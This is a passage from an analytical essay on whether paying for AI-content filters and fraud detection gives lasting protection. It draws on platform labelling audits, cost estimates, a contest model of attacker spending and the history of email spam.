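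The platforms also decide what counts as a problem. LinkedIn's classifiers screen for low quality as well as AI slop, and its product chief admits in PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026) that slop is hard to define. Controls based on whether a machine made the content can hide good work. Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* describes how Meta labelled a photographer's real picture of Mount Fuji "Made with AI" because he had used an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin.

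Platforms have mixed motives. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, notes that many encourage people to make things with AI while trying to limit the results. YouTube began detecting AI videos automatically in May 2026, but The Decoder's *YouTube will try to automatically flag AI videos starting this month* (2026) reports that the labels don't affect recommendations or creators' earnings. On Substack, readers have to request each scan, and writers can switch scanning off for a post. Tech Trenches, in *Substack's AI Detector*, complains that this leaves the work to readers and writers while the feed stays the same.

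People can also move to a service with stricter rules. The Independent's *One Tech Tip* lists several, including Cara, a site for artists that bans AI-generated work. But none of the controls in the table would verify whether an email came from the reader's bank.

### Tests of the free controls

A control that relies on labels can do little about unlabelled AI content. In October 2025, the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and again found the labelling inconsistent.

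Whether a platform labels synthetic content depends largely on whether it reads the mark that the generator adds. IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for photographs, reports that in the second audit LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by Kapwing, a video-editing company, in which 59% of the videos TikTok showed a new account were slop. If TikTok labelled a third of the slop and the slider removed every labelled video, about 80 of every hundred videos would remain and about 39 of those would be slop, so its share would fall only from 59% to about 49%. The slider could do better if it also used evidence that TikTok doesn't turn into labels, but neither Indicator nor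 Kapwing tested it.

There is better evidence on the "Not Interested" button, which Engadget recommends on platforms without an AI setting. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave TikTok accounts a history of watching cooking videos, then copied that history to new accounts to compare the effects of different behavior. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed on accounts that kept watching them, 16% on accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% on accounts that pressed the button, about the same share as for an account with no history.

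The improvement didn't always last. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times with cooking, fitness and sports betting, and had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. AI content may be harder to remove than a topic, because users have to recognise it before they can reject it.

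### What money adds

A group with money can add several kinds of protection:

- a detector that attackers can't query;
- more computation for each item, such as longer searches and second opinions from different models;
- expert readers, who can investigate a document and ring the people it mentions;
- verified channels, such as signed messages or a staffed number for confirming payments;
- lawyers who can get fakes taken down and pursue the people who made them.

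Some of these tools are widely available. TikTok's private watermark protects people who pay nothing. Substack's readers can use Pangram, one of the best text detectors, without buying it, though it scans only texts of more than 100 words published since the feature launched, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. YouTube lets all creators aged 18 or over use a tool that finds deepfakes of a person's face.

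Verified channels depend more on organisation than on wealth. A choir of 50 people can keep a list of everyone's phone numbers and agree never to send money without first calling to confirm the request. Its members would be better protected than a rich man whose relatives won't follow such a rule.

The law can protect people who never hire a lawyer. The American Take It Down Act imposes criminal penalties for publishing sexual deepfakes without consent. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest site for AI-generated pornography closed in May 2025, after the act passed, because a critical service provider had stopped serving the site. But a wealthy victim can still respond faster, and can sue over fakes that the act doesn't cover.

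Paying for a leading AI model does not guarantee a reliable detector. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a NewsGuard test with 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora, after a free online tool had removed the visible watermark. Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI-made 78% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%. The models were probably those available in early 2026, and later ones may do better. The earlier test in which GPT-5 beat specialist tools used well-known political videos, which a model could look up.

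### The price of screening

Suppose the reader's filter processes 5,000 tokens for each of her 73,000 items a year, enough for a long message, the filter's instructions and a few search results. That is 365 million tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, she would pay $1,460 a year, or two cents an item. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of explanation for each item at $20 per million, that would add $730 a year.

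These prices are assumed, but they are close to a measured cost. Desai and colleagues paid $27 to check 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol. At that rate, 73,000 documents would cost about $1,970. Checking the same number at Pangram's standard price would cost about $27,400.

The reader can cut the bill by using a small, cheap model to find the 2% of items that contain a request for money or some other risky action. Checking only those 1,460 items a year at two cents each would cost $29. A richer reader could spend $1 on each item, or $1,460 a year, and get 50 times as much computation. Having five experts read each of these items, at $2 per expert, would cost her $14,600 a year.

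Screening everything with an expensive model also lets attackers waste a user's money. If a message costs a tenth of a cent to send and two cents to screen, an attacker could spend $10 on junk and cost her $200. She therefore needs a cheap first check even if she can afford a better one.

Extra computation can't find evidence that isn't in the message, such as whether the bank has frozen the recipient's account. When computation is cheap, access to people and records therefore becomes more valuable. That access is limited, because a bank clerk can handle only so many calls and a witness may not want to talk to every reader's filter.

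The reader's attention also stays limited. She would spend about 62 hours a year checking alarms from the filter that raised about one false alarm a day. She could pay an assistant $30 an hour to do this, or about $1,900 a year. But the assistant wouldn't know, for example, whether she had promised to lend her cousin money, so she would still have to answer some questions herself.

### Seeing attacks early

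A private filter can be harder for attackers to study than a popular one, but it is also exposed to fewer attacks. If a new fraud reaches one person in 10,000 at random, an email provider with 100 million accounts receives about 10,000 copies. If one recipient in 100 reports it, the provider has 100 reports to learn from. A company with 1,000 employees will probably receive no copies. If one employee does get the message, the chance that any colleague gets it too is only about 10%, so the company's filter will usually have no other copy to compare it with.

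Platforms also have evidence that an individual can't collect. Mediafax's *TikTok ia măsuri împotriva conturilor care publică exclusiv conținut generat de IA* reports that TikTok planned to test ways to find accounts devoted to AI spam about politics, health or money. Signs of such accounts include highly standardised videos and the buying and selling of followers. LinkedIn uses members' reports of slop to tune its classifiers.

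A wealthy company can learn about some frauds by paying a security firm that pools reports from many clients. It can also add a private check that attackers can't test their messages against in advance. Using both should work better than using either alone against a fraud sent to many people. But pooled reports help little against a message written for one finance director, because nobody else has received it.

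Research on how detectors improve with scale also suggests that examples are the bottleneck. *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (2025) built a collection with 8.8 million fake images from 102 generation methods. The average error fell along a power law as the number of methods in the training data grew. In general terms,

$$\text{error} = A\,N^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of methods, and $A$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the results. If $\beta$ were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as many methods, and cutting it to a tenth would take 100 times as many. A rich group can buy more computers, but it can't train on a generation method that nobody has seen yet.

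A power law for the average error also says little about the worst case, such as Pangram's trouble with text from Muse Glimmer.

### Better models on each side

The group could try to stay ahead by using the best closed models, which only their developers can run, while attackers use open models on their own computers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that gap persisted, the group would have to replace any defence that relied on having a better model several times a year.

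Even this may overstate the advantage. Attackers can pay for many of the same closed models and use them for fraud, because a polite email asking a company to update a supplier's bank details looks like ordinary office work. Attackers also don't need the most capable model. Muse Glimmer, which was hard for Pangram to detect, is an open model. The group's lead over ordinary users is just as uncertain, because those users can often subscribe to the same model the day it comes out.

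The group can spend more on each use of a model and replace its filters quickly, but these advantages last only as long as it keeps paying for them.

### When attackers spend more on richer targets

A group with more to lose also gives attackers more reason to spend. The Hong Kong criminals who faked a whole video meeting were after large company transfers, and the same effort would have made no sense against someone with $500 in the bank.

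A simple contest model shows how much this could matter. Let $W$ be what the attacker gains if he succeeds, $d$ what the defender spends and $a$ what the attacker spends. Assume that he succeeds with probability $a/(a+d)$. His expected profit is $Wa/(a+d) - a$, which is highest when $a = \sqrt{Wd} - d$. His chance of success is then

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{d}{W}}$$

The chance depends only on the share of the prize that the defender spends on protection.

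| Prize for the attacker | Spent on defence | Attacker's best spending | His chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $900 | 90% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $900,000 | 90% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $2.2 million | 68% |
| $10,000 | $1,460 | $2,360 | 62% |
| $10 million | $1,460 | $119,000 | 99% |

The percentages come from the assumed formula and are far too high for ordinary fraud, but the comparison between rows is useful. The rich defender spends 1,000 times as much as the poor one but is no safer per attack, because her attacker also spends 1,000 times as much. This resembles the strategy-stealing assumption, in which each side's influence stays in proportion to its resources. If both defenders buy the same $1,460 filter, the rich one does worse.

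The model leaves out defences that an attacker can't overcome by spending more. If a company always calls a supplier back before changing the supplier's bank details, the attacker has to bribe an employee or take over the supplier's phone, which adds risk as well as cost. The model also assumes that the attacker knows how much the target is worth. Attackers may put less effort into targeting a wealthy person who keeps her finances private.

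### What happened to email spam

Email is the longest test so far of whether filters can beat cheap, automated messages. Large providers trained classifiers on messages that users reported, tracked which senders had a bad record and checked whether messages really came from the domain in the sender's address. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, but the difference from an unfiltered inbox is easy to see. People with free accounts got this protection too, because it depended on having many users.

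Spam remained expensive for society despite filtering, however. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide, so spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. Rao and Reiley added that the costs would have been much higher if companies hadn't invested in filters.

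Spammers could survive on very few customers. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a spam network and tracked nearly 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases, about one per 12.5 million. With returns that low, even a small rise in the cost of sending could make a campaign unprofitable.

Some criminals now send fewer, better-targeted messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often using a hijacked account, and asks an employee to make a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 21,442 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. The total is nearly 14 times spammers' revenue, though the two figures are different measures from different years. Many of the victims are companies, which can pay for better email security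 than a household can but also have more to steal.

Several advantages that defenders have against spam should carry over to synthetic content. Pooled reports still expose a campaign that reaches many people, a sender's record is hard to fake from a new account, and fraudsters need a bank account to receive the money.

Repetition is the main advantage that filters will lose. Old spam was easy to catch partly because millions of people received nearly the same text, but AI now lets a criminal hold personal conversations on the scale of a mass mailing. Spam filters also benefited from one provider seeing a whole inbox. The reader's 200 items arrive through many apps and phone calls, and no single company sees them all.

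The history of spam therefore supports shared defences more than private ones. It also suggests that when filters make one kind of attack unprofitable, some attackers will instead target people who are worth more effort.

### What would show a lasting lead

Researchers could follow protected users and ordinary users through several generations of AI models. For each generation, they would record how many attacks each group faced, how many succeeded, how much money people lost and how many honest messages their filters blocked. The invented figures below show the share of attacks that succeed against each group in three possible futures.

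| | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead lasts | 2% and 10% | 2% and 10% | 2% and 11% | 2% and 10% |
| Ordinary users catch up | 2% and 10% | 2% and 7% | 2% and 4% | 2% and 2.5% |
| Attackers catch up | 2% and 10% | 4% and 10% | 7% and 11% | 10% and 11% |

A single test in the first generation couldn't show which of these futures to expect. The second would be good news because the protection some people bought early would later reach everyone. In the third, the protected group would have paid only for a delay.

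A study would need to count attacks as well as losses, because a wealthy group that faced ten times as many serious attempts could stop a larger share of them and still lose more than other groups. People who buy expensive filters may also be more careful to begin with. To separate the filter's effect from that of caution, researchers could offer the filter free to a random half of the people who applied for it, and keep the offer open as new models appeared.

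A smaller difference between the groups would require a larger study. About 140 attacks on each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 10%, but detecting one between 2% and 4% would take about 1,140. At the assumed rate of seven attacks per person a year, reaching 1,140 would require following at least 163 people in each group for a year, and more if attacks on the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Banks and insurers would be useful partners because they already record many of the losses, though they rarely see failed attempts.
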